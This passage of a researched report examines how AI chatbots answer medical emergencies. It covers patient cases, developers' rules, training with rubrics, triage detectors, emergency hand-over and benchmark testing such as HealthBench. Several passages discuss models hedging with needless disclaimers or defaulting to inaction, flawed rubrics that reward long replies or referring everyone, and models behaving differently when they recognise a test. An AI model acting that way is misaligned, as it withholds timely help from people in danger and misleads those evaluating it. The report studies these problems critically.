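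Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. After replies with a disclaimer, 50% to 89% said they would, depending on the reply. The 89% was for a reply that called heartburn "never dangerous" and told the user to ignore it, so the bad advice may have worried people more than the disclaimer did. The figures for replies without a disclaimer cover a similar range, though some of them don't add up.

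This survey asked people what they would do, and it can't separate the effects of accuracy, tone and disclaimers. The researchers didn't test every combination, the disclaimers varied in wording, and everyone saw the replies in the same order. The results still give some reason to doubt that moving a disclaimer to the top of a search page, or anywhere else, would protect many people.

### Three patients who asked an AI

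A few case reports describe what real patients did. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 63-year-old man in Switzerland who had episodes of double vision after a heart procedure. He already suspected a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation that would save him a trip to hospital. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. ChatGPT replied that it was possible and usually passed, and that he should tell his doctor.

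He stayed at home and called an ambulance about 24 hours later when the symptoms returned. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that is often a warning sign of a stroke. He recovered fully.

Other factors contributed to the delay that the title blames on ChatGPT. The doctor who performed the procedure had also called the symptoms harmless, though he had told the man to see a GP or go to the emergency department if they came back. The man's question to ChatGPT was general and left out his double vision and his fear of a stroke. When Saenger and colleagues told ChatGPT that they had the symptoms and asked directly about a stroke, it advised urgent care.

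In August 2025, a man in Japan in his early sixties mistook his heart attack for toothache and tiredness. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi, 2026) describes how he typed his symptoms into an AI system, which the paper doesn't name. The system told him to contact the emergency services at once, without listing possible causes. His symptoms had begun at 11.40am, and the advice came at about 11.45. Although the advice was clear, he repeated his question twice before asking his family to call at 11.51. Doctors reopened the blocked artery that afternoon.

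A 15-year-old boy asked ChatGPT about sudden, severe pain in one testicle while he was alone at home and reluctant to disturb his family. *Generative Artificial Intelligence as a First Responder in Adolescent Testicular Torsion* (Alami, Soboh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reply began "Do not wait at home. Call an adult immediately". The testicle had twisted and lost its blood supply, but he reached hospital within about two hours and surgeons saved it. Surgery within six hours succeeds in more than 90% of such cases. The reply also listed pain lasting "more than one hour" among the reasons to go, which could have led a more hesitant boy to wait until an hour had passed.

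Single cases like these show that an AI answer can come just before a dangerous delay or a timely call, but not how often either happens. Nobody writes up the thousands of ordinary conversations, and doctors are more likely to publish a striking rescue or failure. The cases also don't show what the patient would have done without the AI. The Japanese man's pain was persistent and his family was at home, so he might well have called anyway an hour later, though an hour's delay matters when an artery is blocked.

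### What this means for the reply

None of these researchers compared two versions of an AI system's emergency answer and measured how people acted on them while frightened. The table separates tested claims from reasonable inferences.

| Part of the reply | What the evidence favours | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One action per step, in few words | Tested on call handlers' spoken scripts; inferred for AI replies |
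| Order | One clear level of care before any list of causes | Inferred from the conversations that Bean and colleagues studied |
| Getting help | Separate steps for calling and for fetching a defibrillator | Partly tested, in two apps that also differed in other ways |
| Reading level | Short, common words | Inferred |
| Voice | Counting and encouragement that continue during CPR | Inferred from helpers who stopped when the voice paused |
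| Warnings | A specific reason to call, in place of a general disclaimer | Inferred; the survey measured only intentions |

Older chatbots did badly on reading level. The usual measure is the Flesch reading ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, higher scores mean easier text, and anything below 50 is generally considered difficult. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* reports a score of 34 for ChatGPT 3.5's answers about cardiac arrest. Bing's first-aid advice for heart attacks, for both the United States and the Gambia, required the reading skills of a 17- or 18-year-old American student. "Push as hard as you can" scores about 116 because every word has one syllable. "Commence chest compressions immediately" scores about −30, despite being two words shorter. A good score isn't enough, because the formula doesn't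 measure whether the instruction is right or whether the reader can follow it.

A short reply can't answer all the worries that hold people back from helping. A reply that covered the patient's weight, the fear of breaking ribs and the suspicion that it is already too late would be far too long to read in an emergency. Call handlers solve this by answering a worry only when the caller raises it. An AI system could do the same by voice if it kept listening after the first instruction and the helper could reply without picking up the phone.

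## How can a system be trained and built to respond well?

By default, a language model tends to give a worried person a long answer, as GPT-5.5 did when a user wrote that they felt dizzy. Its developer can shorten and reorder such answers through training, standing instructions in the prompt, or separate software that handles some decisions instead of the model. The developer first has to decide what the model should do when someone's life may be at risk.

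### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. In the 27 October 2025 version, only OpenAI can set rules at the two highest levels, "root" and "system". Instructions from developers, meaning businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, rank below these, followed by instructions from users. A pharmacy chain that builds a chatbot on one of these models can therefore change the chatbot's behaviour only in ways that the root and system rules allow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still describes the document as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

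The default for medical advice is at the developer level, so the pharmacy chain could change it. Under this default, the model informs the user, adds a short disclaimer or a suggestion to seek qualified help, and leaves "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional" to the professional. "Give him five back blows" is definitive advice, but first aid doesn't need a licensed professional, so the default shouldn't apply to it. A model trained to hedge on medical questions may still hedge on first aid.

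Emergency referral seems to rank above the rules at developer and user level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" separately from those rules. If the rule still ranks above them, a business customer can't switch it off. OpenAI also promises easy access to trustworthy "safety-critical information" in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and encourages its business customers to offer the same but doesn't require it.

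The provision that the model should default to inaction when two root-level rules conflict is poorly suited to emergencies. Inaction is sensible if someone asks for help with a weapon, but a man with chest pain may be worse off with no answer than with an imperfect one.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models. It lists several things Claude should do by default whatever its operator (a business that builds on the model) says. One is that Claude should always "refer users to relevant emergency services or provide basic safety information" when life is at risk. If a passenger tells an airline's booking assistant built on Claude that her husband has crushing chest pain, it should give her the emergency number even if the airline has told it to discuss only flights. The rule guarantees little more than that, since "Call 911" alone would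 satisfy it.

Askell and Carlsmith also treat excessive caution as a failure, and they list needless disclaimers and timid answers to medical questions among the things to avoid. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

Google publishes less on this point. Its policy guidelines for the Gemini app rule out false statements that could seriously damage someone's health or safety. They are mainly a list of things the app shouldn't produce, and they leave open whether it must give an emergency number and whether a business customer can stop it from giving one.

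Both OpenAI and Anthropic admit that their models don't always follow the rules. Training is how they try to close the gap.

### Learning from examples

In the simplest kind of training, clinicians write good replies to a large set of messages. The developer then adjusts the model so that, given each message, it assigns a higher probability to each successive word of the clinician's reply. After enough examples, the model writes similar replies to messages it hasn't seen.

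*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows how much training examples can change a model, although this model learned to choose an urgency level instead of writing a reply. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on records from the emergency department of an American children's hospital, where nurses sort patients into five levels. On 353 test cases, the model disagreed with the nurse 52% of the time before this training, 42% after 2,000 examples, 36% after 10,000, and 26% at its best, after some 70,000 or more.

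Training the model on 245 expert-written cases from the triage handbook helped less, and the model still over-triaged 37% of the test patients. A few hundred example answers from a panel of doctors may therefore not be enough to teach a chatbot to tell urgent cases from less urgent ones.

The model also learns the habits of whoever supplied the examples. When physicians reviewed the first 100 test cases, they agreed with the level the nurse had assigned in only 74, so some of what the model learned was probably wrong.

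### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning can teach a model which mistakes are serious, which examples of good replies don't show. The model writes several replies to the same message, a grader scores each one, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The grader often uses a rubric, a list of criteria with points, like those doctors wrote for OpenAI's HealthBench test. Another language model usually does the grading because training involves far more replies than clinicians could read.

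Suppose a woman in Britain types, "My husband's choking on steak and can't make a sound." The table gives two invented rubrics for the reply.

| Criterion | First rubric | Corrected rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call 999 | 10 | 10 |
| Up to five back blows | 3 | 10 |
| Then up to five abdominal thrusts | 3 | 5 |
| Keep alternating | 2 | 3 |
| CPR if he collapses | 2 | 2 |
| Each extra fact about choking | 1 | −1, to a limit of −10 |
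| Gives her anything else to read or do before the first back blow | 0 | −10 |

The model writes three replies. One is only "Call 999 now". Another gives the back blows and thrusts in order, tells the user to call if the first round fails, and explains what to do if the person choking collapses. The longest puts the same steps after 12 facts about the causes and prevention of choking.

| Reply | First rubric | Corrected rubric |
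|---|---|---|
| Referral only | 10 | 0 |
| Short instructions | 20 | 30 |
| Long instructions | 32 | 10 |

One common training method compares each reply's score with the group's average. Under the first rubric, the average is 20.7, so training makes the long reply more likely and the short reply, the best of the three, slightly less likely. Under the corrected rubric, the average falls to 13.3, and only the short reply scores above it. Much of this change comes from the penalty for delay. A developer can apply the same penalty to a reply that asks a question before telling the user to call an ambulance for someone unresponsive.

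Neither rubric stops the model from sending everyone to hospital, because both score responses to real emergencies. Suppose a man writes that he choked on some toast but coughed it up and feels fine. If "Call 999" earns 10 points on every message, the model will learn to write it to him too. The training set also needs messages about harmless incidents, with a penalty for telling those users to call an ambulance.

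Setting that penalty takes some care. Let a correct referral earn 10 points, an unnecessary one lose x points, and p be the probability of an emergency. On average, referring then scores better than not referring when

p > x / (x + 10)

A seemingly fair penalty of 10 for false alarms sets the threshold for advising emergency care at 50%, so a model trained with it would leave a man with a 40% chance of a heart attack at home. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1%, which requires a penalty of about 0.1.

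That holds only if emergencies are as common in training as in real use. If they make up half the training messages but 1% of real ones, a penalty of 10 gives the right threshold after all. A message worded in a way that is equally typical of emergencies and non-emergencies has a 50% chance of being an emergency in training, but only a 1% chance when it comes from a real user. A developer who combines the tiny penalty with the half-and-half training set would get a model that refers almost everybody.

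Another risk is that a grader with only a rubric may miss a harmful step that nobody thought to list. The graders that Salvi and colleagues used, by contrast, had a reference answer.

Training a model on a narrow behavior can also affect its other behavior in unwanted ways. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model taught always to recommend professional help on emotional topics might conclude that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the user. The same might happen to a model rewarded for adding a disclaimer to every medical reply. They raise this as a general concern about training and don't test it on emergency queries.

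### A detector and a reviewed card

Training can make a good reply more likely, but it can't guarantee the wording. For the most common emergencies, a company can instead show a card that clinicians have written and approved, similar to the fixed panels on some search pages. A detector estimates whether each incoming message describes an emergency and which kind, and the system shows the matching card when the estimate is above a set threshold. The card might have a version for each country and a date by which someone has to review it. The main model can keep writing below the card or wait for the user's next message.

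A detector can be very fast. Aljohani and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on the same triage task. It took 0.006 seconds per case and disagreed with the nurses 29% of the time, close to the larger model's 26%.

Catching emergencies in patients' own messages is harder. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* reports a test on 300 messages from an online medical service, 26 of which annotators had labelled as emergencies. BioBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, caught seven. The two best systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a simple classifier that mainly counts words and pairs of words, each caught 17.

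The word-counting classifier assigned about a quarter of the emergencies to a routine appointment or self-care. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini rated every emergency they missed one level too low, as urgent, which means a clinician should review the case within 24 to 48 hours. A card shown for everything these models rated urgent or higher would have reached all 26 people.

It would also have reached many others. When two models both classified a message as urgent but not an emergency, they were right only about a quarter of the time. The annotators were not clinicians, and because there were only 26 emergencies, a single case changes the result by about four percentage points.

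The same study tested sending a message to a human reviewer whenever two models disagreed about it, which happened for 32% to 43% of messages. No company could hire enough reviewers to do this for a chatbot that gets tens of millions of health questions a day. When the models disagree, the chatbot could instead ask the user a question or show a short list of warning signs at almost no cost.

Showing the wrong first-aid card may do more harm than showing none, for example if the system gives choking instructions to someone whose throat is swelling after a wasp sting. When an emergency is very likely but its type is unclear, a plain card with the emergency number is safer.

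### Running a protocol

Few companies could write a card for every complaint, and a user who reports stomach pain needs to be asked questions more than to be shown a card. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, October 2026) tested software that makes a language model work through the protocols of telephone triage nurses. The test used 314 of the Schmitt-Thompson guidelines for adults.

The software starts with a short note like those triage nurses write during calls. The model, GPT-5.2 in this study, extracts the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A search then narrows the 314 guidelines to the 50 whose titles match best, and the model chooses one and answers yes or no to every question in it. A fixed rule, not the model, then picks the disposition attached to the most urgent "yes". Some questions redirect the case to another guideline, and the process starts again there.

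In one example, a 59-year-old woman suddenly couldn't lift her left arm, but the weakness disappeared within five minutes and she now feels normal. Under the protocol, the brief weakness alone is enough to send her to the emergency department, whereas a model that weighs everything together might count her recovery as a sign of lower risk.

The researchers compared the software with three simpler ways of using GPT-5.2 on 566 invented cases, which had 14 possible dispositions.

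| Method | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model with the chosen guideline pasted into the prompt | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |

On a subset of 50 cases, ALLMTS got 98% right, under-triaging one and over-triaging none. Five expert triage nurses chose the correct disposition 94.4% of the time on the same cases.

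Most of the improvement came from letting the model read the right guideline, which raised accuracy from 47% to 90%. Searching the open web added only three points. This is good evidence for limiting an AI system's sources to approved guidelines, at least when the system can find the one that fits. Having the model follow the guideline's questions step by step added another five points.

The 47% understates how well the model performs alone. It had to tell apart levels such as "call your doctor now" and "see a doctor within four hours", and nobody would expect it to guess one company's exact definitions. With only five levels to choose from, it was right 67% of the time, though it still over-triaged a quarter of the cases.

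ALLMTS was also more consistent. When 50 cases were run ten times each using the five levels, ALLMTS got 47 right every time, compared with 28 for the model alone. The model alone got 12 wrong every time, so running it repeatedly and taking the most common answer wouldn't have corrected those.

### Where the protocol breaks down

The test heavily favoured ALLMTS. The company that owns the guidelines wrote the cases, building each around a single question in one guideline. The researchers' organisation is a software partner of that company. On two sets of cases from other researchers, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%, and ALLMTS under-triaged 34% and 29% of cases. The under-triage figures include cases where the software returned no answer, which accounted for more than half the errors on the first set.

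According to clinical experts, those outside cases lacked the detail the guidelines require. ALLMTS treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. That works for a nurse's note, because the nurse has asked about symptoms. It would be dangerous with the message "My stomach's been hurting a bit since lunch", which doesn't mention fainting, black stools or a late period. The software would treat all three as absent and might well recommend staying at home.

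Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can also answer "unknown" and then either ask the caller or pass the case to a nurse. Until someone tests it with the public, the 95% figure applies only to complete notes about adults. To help users who never answer, a public version could turn the most dangerous open questions into a list of warning signs in its first reply.

### A triage instruction in the prompt

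The simplest change is to add an instruction to the prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried this on the 60 ChatGPT Health cases, rewritten in patients' own words. They told the model, in several paragraphs, to act as an experienced clinician doing remote triage, separate how serious a condition may be from how soon the patient must be seen, and then choose one of four levels of care.

With the instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant got 90.0% of the cases right, the best result in the paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 66.7%, the worst of nine configurations. The table compares six of these configurations with the same models' results without the instruction.

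| Model | Free-text answer | One-letter answer | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 74.2% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 85.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.7% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.7% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 81.7% | 66.7% |

Compared with the one-letter column, the instruction helped the two OpenAI models by about three points each and hurt the other four. Compared with the free-text answers, it seems to help four of the six models, GPT-5.3 Instant by 16 points. The one-letter comparison is fairer because the instruction also makes the model commit to a fixed category, which alone raised most scores.

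Each configuration was run only once, and a single case changes the score by 1.7 points, so the small differences mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall of 15 points is harder to attribute to chance. Both Claude models did slightly better with the instruction when their extended reasoning was off. A company that writes such an instruction has to test it on the exact model and settings it plans to release, and test it again when either changes.

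### Models small enough to work offline

A hiker who breaks a leg in a valley without mobile data can't reach a large model on a company's servers, but a small model might run on the phone itself. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Stored at four bits each, they take up about 3.5 gigabytes, which a recent high-end phone can hold.

Aljohani and colleagues ran their model on hospital computers, where the trained version took 0.16 seconds per case. It would run more slowly on a phone. Its rate of disagreement with the nurses was 26%, compared with 57% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024.

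The larger model, GPT-4o, was safer in one respect, because it less often underrated the urgency of patients the nurse had placed in the second-highest level. These errors affected 2.3% of all patients, compared with 6.3% for the trained small model. GPT-4o achieved this by over-triaging half the patients, so the two models may differ more in their threshold for urgency than in how well they recognise illness. The study also left out mental-health cases and most of the sickest children, who had gone straight to a doctor.

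More elaborate designs made the small model worse. Adding retrieved passages from the triage handbook raised the trained model's disagreement from 26% to 66% and the time per case to 12.6 seconds. The same handbook lowered GPT-4o's disagreement from 57% to 48%. The contrast with ALLMTS suggests that retrieval helps most when it delivers the one guideline that fits and the model can use it. Having three or four copies of the small model vote, or debate and then vote, took 21 to 56 seconds and raised disagreement to 33–44%.

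Choosing an urgency level is easier than writing safe instructions. The first-aid model that Salvi and colleagues trained for phones gave some dangerous advice, while ChatCPR, also built on a fairly small model, did far better at a single task. On a phone without a connection, a small detector with stored instruction cards looks safer than a small model that writes its own advice. The cards would need little storage, since a hundred pages of text take up less space than one photograph.

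### How the designs compare

| Design | Speed | Coverage | How it explains its advice | When nothing prepared fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model on its own | Seconds | Any question | Gives reasons, but these may not be what produced the advice | Answers anyway, well or badly |
| Detector and card | A fraction of a second | Emergencies that have a card | Names the guideline behind the card | Shows a general referral or nothing |
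| Model limited to approved guidelines | Seconds, plus the search | Whatever the guidelines cover | Links to the passage | Refers, or falls back on its training |
| Protocol software | Several model steps in a row | Complaints that have a protocol | Shows the question that decided the case | May return no answer, as in 9 of the 566 ALLMTS cases |
| Small model on a phone | Depends on the phone | Whatever its training covered | Much like a larger model, less reliably | Likely to guess |

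No design does well on every criterion, but a system can use several in turn. A card suits cardiac arrest because seconds matter and the steps hardly vary. For stomach pain or a fever in an adult, spending a minute on a protocol's questions usually does little harm. No British card covers the cobra bite in Leeds, so a large model with access to a foreign guideline may be the best option available.

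How the parts work together needs as much care as the parts themselves. The software should give the model the card's text and have it continue from there, so that the model doesn't contradict the card. The software also needs a rule for failures. For example, when the protocol returns no answer, the system should show a list of warning signs with the emergency number instead of treating the case as harmless.

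### Building the hand-over

A hand-over can be a simple button that opens the phone's dialler with 999 already filled in, so that the user only has to confirm. Placing the call automatically is harder. Android, for example, lets an ordinary app open the dialler with an emergency number but blocks the command that would place the call without the user. An automatic call therefore needs the cooperation of the company that makes the phone's software.

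A good reason to place the call from the phone rather than the AI company's servers is that, in many countries, a phone that dials the emergency number also sends its location to the emergency service. A call over the internet might reach the wrong control room with no location attached. The phone's location is misleading if the patient is somewhere else, like the mother in Indonesia, so the system has to check where the patient is before it places a call.

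The system could also pass on the patient's age, the symptoms, the time they began and the address in a few lines, so that a frightened caller wouldn't have to repeat them. Where the emergency service accepts texts, the system could prepare one for the user to send, which would help someone who can't speak.

Phones can already call emergency services automatically, but a sensor usually triggers the call. Recent iPhones and Google's Pixel phones can detect a severe car crash and call for help if the owner doesn't respond to an alert. Google's Pixel Watch 3 can do the same in some countries when it can no longer detect the wearer's pulse. Even sensors can cause false alarms. In the first winter after Apple launched crash detection, falling skiers set off many calls to emergency centres in Colorado.

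A chatbot has weaker evidence of an emergency than a crash sensor does. Many users never write back after the first answer, so a system that called an ambulance whenever someone described chest pain and then stopped replying would do so for thousands of people who had just read the answer and put the phone down. A chatbot would do better to ask users' permission in advance, show a countdown they can cancel, and call automatically only for the most serious messages.

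### What phones and assistants offer

Someone with a phone can usually reach help without a chatbot. On iPhones and many Android phones, pressing a side button a few times starts an emergency mode that calls the local emergency number and can alert chosen contacts. A voice assistant can also call the number on request, which helps a person whose hands are occupied or covered in blood.

Smart speakers are more limited, and many can't call the emergency services directly. Alexa Emergency Assist, a paid service that Amazon launched in the United States in 2023, connects the user to an agent who can request an ambulance. A family that assumes any speaker can do this may not learn that theirs can't until there is an emergency.

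Apple's satellite service for places without mobile signal is the closest thing to a written hand-over. The user taps answers to a few questions about what has happened, and the iPhone sends the answers and its location to the emergency services or a relay centre. The questions are fixed, so this doesn't require a language model.

Chatbots mostly offer links and phone numbers. Under the parental controls that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in September 2025, trained reviewers can also alert a parent when a teenager's messages suggest a risk of self-harm. But human review takes time, and a teenager who has already swallowed tablets needs an ambulance first.

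For most other users, the chatbot conversation and the emergency call remain separate. A system can make the call easier with no new technology by leaving a short script on the screen for the caller to read aloud: "My father is 68. He collapsed five minutes ago, he won't wake up and he's making snoring noises."

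## How should a system be tested, and who can require it?

Most of the tests described so far examined one part of an AI system, such as the wording of its CPR instructions or its choice of triage level. Before release, a company needs to test the whole product as the public will use it, including its searches, first-aid cards and phone numbers.

### What a convincing test contains

| Kind of case | Example | What counts as a failure |
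|---|---|---|
| Named emergency | A husband is choking and can't make a sound | A wrong or missing step, or anything to read before the first one |
| Unnamed emergency | Pain low on one side and a late period | Advice to wait |
| Harmless look-alike | A man coughed up his toast and feels fine | Telling him to call an ambulance |
| Symptoms played down | "Dad's chest is tight but Mum says it's stress" | Less urgent advice than without Mum's remark |
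| Another country or language | A stroke message in Japanese, sent from Osaka | An emergency number that doesn't work there |
| Follow-up answer | "Yes, she's very hard to wake" | Keeping the earlier, milder advice |
| Live search | The same question every week | A warning or number that disappears |

Each test emergency should be paired with a harmless case that differs in only one or two facts, so that a system can't pass by sending everyone to hospital. The messages should also read like real ones, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. They should not include lettered answer options, because these alone change the results.

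Researchers have rarely tested what happens after the first reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted follow-up answers "the most important missing experiment" in the field. They want the tester to write the patient's answers in advance instead of having a second AI model play the patient. The tester can prepare a sheet of facts for each case, reveal a fact only when the system asks for it, and reply "I don't know" to anything else. Because many real users never write back, the tester should score the first reply as if the conversation ended there, then score the final advice separately.

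A test has to be adapted as well as translated to work in another country. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 health conversations and their marking criteria to Japan, for example by replacing foreign ambulance numbers with 119. They then marked 18 models against both the adapted criteria and a plain machine translation. The models' ranking stayed much the same, but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked the same answers again. A company can therefore use a translated test to rank models roughly, but not to check whether users in Japan get the right advice.

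If a system searches the live web, the tester should repeat the same questions from several locations and save the pages the system retrieved each time. If an answer gets worse, the saved pages help show whether a website or the model changed.

### How HealthBench works

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is a large public test of open-ended health answers. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, most of which came from AI models. The model under test replies to the last message in each conversation.

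Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and −8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. An answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

The conversations fall into seven themes, one of which is emergency referrals. That theme includes clear emergencies, cases that could be emergencies depending on facts the user hasn't given, and non-emergencies, so a model can lose points for a false alarm as well as for missing an emergency.

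Another model, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as "met" or "not met". OpenAI checked these decisions against 60,896 judgements by physicians, which *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) later analysed. OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". Because the physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, a grader that always chose "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a sample, it scored 0.707, and physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

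GPT-4.1 therefore grades about as consistently as a physician, but physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. The check also covered only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. About 85% of the criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used were specific to one conversation, and there is much less evidence that GPT-4.1 grades those well.

### Google's AI Overviews on HealthBench

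Agnoli and colleagues asked Google 3,611 HealthBench questions between 16 and 18 September 2026 and graded the AI Overviews. On the 413 emergency-referral questions with a relevant criterion, the overviews advised care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time and failed to do so about 21 times.

The overviews scored only 38.2% overall. Much of the loss came from missing content, and HealthBench's physicians wrote the criteria with longer answers in mind, so a short reply that suits an emergency could also lose points. The errors are more worrying. Physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim.

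The researchers urge Google to turn off AI Overviews for complex or risky questions. Their results don't support doing this for every emergency, because AI Overviews earned more points on emergency-referral questions than on any other theme, and the researchers didn't test whether users would do better with ordinary search results.

### What a high average can hide

A company could truthfully advertise very different HealthBench scores for the same model, depending on which part of the test it reports. OpenAI reported that its older model o3 scored 59.8% on the full test, 31.6% on the hardest questions and 92.8% on the criteria that at least two physicians had validated.

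An average score also hides the occasional terrible answer. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case scores on HealthBench were a third lower than average scores. Someone in an emergency may ask only once, so a tester should run each case several times and report the worst score as well as the average.

In an overall score, credit for minor points can also offset serious omissions. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) tested three models on five clinical tasks, with criteria weighted from trivial to critical. The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. Five tasks are too few to give reliable rates, and all three models did very badly on one of them, a twin pregnancy with dangerously high blood pressure. The gap is still a good reason to report results on critical criteria separately.

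Averages across topics can also hide weak spots. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) reports that leading models handled children's symptoms correctly almost every time but gave dangerous advice on particular groups of questions.

Some errors don't affect an answer's score. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in each of a set of answers from o3 and compared the scores with those of the originals. On HealthBench, the most common result was no change. The original scored higher than the altered answer in most pairs for only three of 13 types of error. The criteria often covered under-triage, which is reassuring for emergencies, but they often missed wrong doses and wrong thresholds. A reply that told a parent to wait 50 minutes instead of five before a second adrenaline injection could keep full marks unless a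 criterion specified the five-minute interval.

Checking each claim against web pages caught about 78% of the planted errors in 380 pairs where the error had left the score unchanged. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, so a clinician would have many false alarms to sort through.

The wording of the criteria also affects scores. When *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split criteria that combined several requirements, scores on the affected conversations changed by up to 15.9 percentage points. "Tells the user to call 999 and start CPR" should be two criteria, because a reply that does only one needs a different correction from a reply that does neither.

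A stricter scoring rule would prevent good marks elsewhere from hiding a dangerous mistake. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an answer with any safety-critical error scores zero. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) keeps the total score and flags such errors separately, including a dangerous delay in sending the patient for care. The flag seems more useful to developers because they can see both what went wrong and what the answer got right. Both methods depend on someone listing the dangerous errors in advance.

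### Newer tests and scores

HealthBench has been public since 2025, so developers can train on it, and some use similar rubrics as a training signal. *LiveMedBench* (2026) is a newer test designed to avoid questions that models have already seen. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents in conversations with patients. It compared AI graders with clinicians and counted scores within one point on a five-point scale as agreement. That margin would be too loose for triage, where a one-level difference can mean an appointment tomorrow instead of an ambulance.

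OpenAI's successor test, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' questions rather than the public's. Physicians wrote about a third of the examples to expose weaknesses, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's). When the test launched, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, and physicians' answers scored 43.7. LLM Reference lists 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists 66.0 for Claude Fable 5. These last two scores are not directly comparable because OpenAI and Anthropic score the test differently.

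None of these scores covers emergencies alone, and the public often uses a different model from the one whose scores are publicized. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the free default, performed comparably to its frontier models on the company's own health tests. Publishing the free model's rate of missed emergencies would be more useful for public safety.

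### How many cases are enough

Suppose a system handles 300 emergencies without a failure. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because the tester may have been lucky. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result reasonably allows, known as the 95% upper bound:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

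The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a system passes 300 cases without a failure, the bound is 1%. A single failure raises it noticeably.

| Independent cases | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

If a chatbot received 40,000 emergency queries a day, the hypothetical figure from the first section, a 1% failure rate would mean 400 bad answers daily. To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, a company needs 3,000 test cases with no failures. It also needs enough cases of each emergency. If 300 cases are split evenly among ten emergencies, only 30 involve stroke. Even with no failures in those 30, the company can claim only that its failure rate for stroke is below 10%.

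The same reasoning applies to advertised safety scores. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that physicians rated GPT-6 Astra clinically safe on 99% of 325 tasks involving patients' records. If that means three tasks were unsafe, the upper bound on the unsafe rate is about 2.4%. These tasks weren't emergencies, so they provide no direct evidence about how the model would answer an emergency query.

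The bound also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle. Invented vignettes don't satisfy that assumption, no matter how many are used.

### Why variants are not independent cases

The 16 variants of each vignette in the ChatGPT Health test are not 16 separate emergencies, because a system that misjudges the underlying illness will probably fail most of them together. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases such variants are worth:

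effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of variants per vignette, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one vignette are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different vignettes) to 1 (identical).

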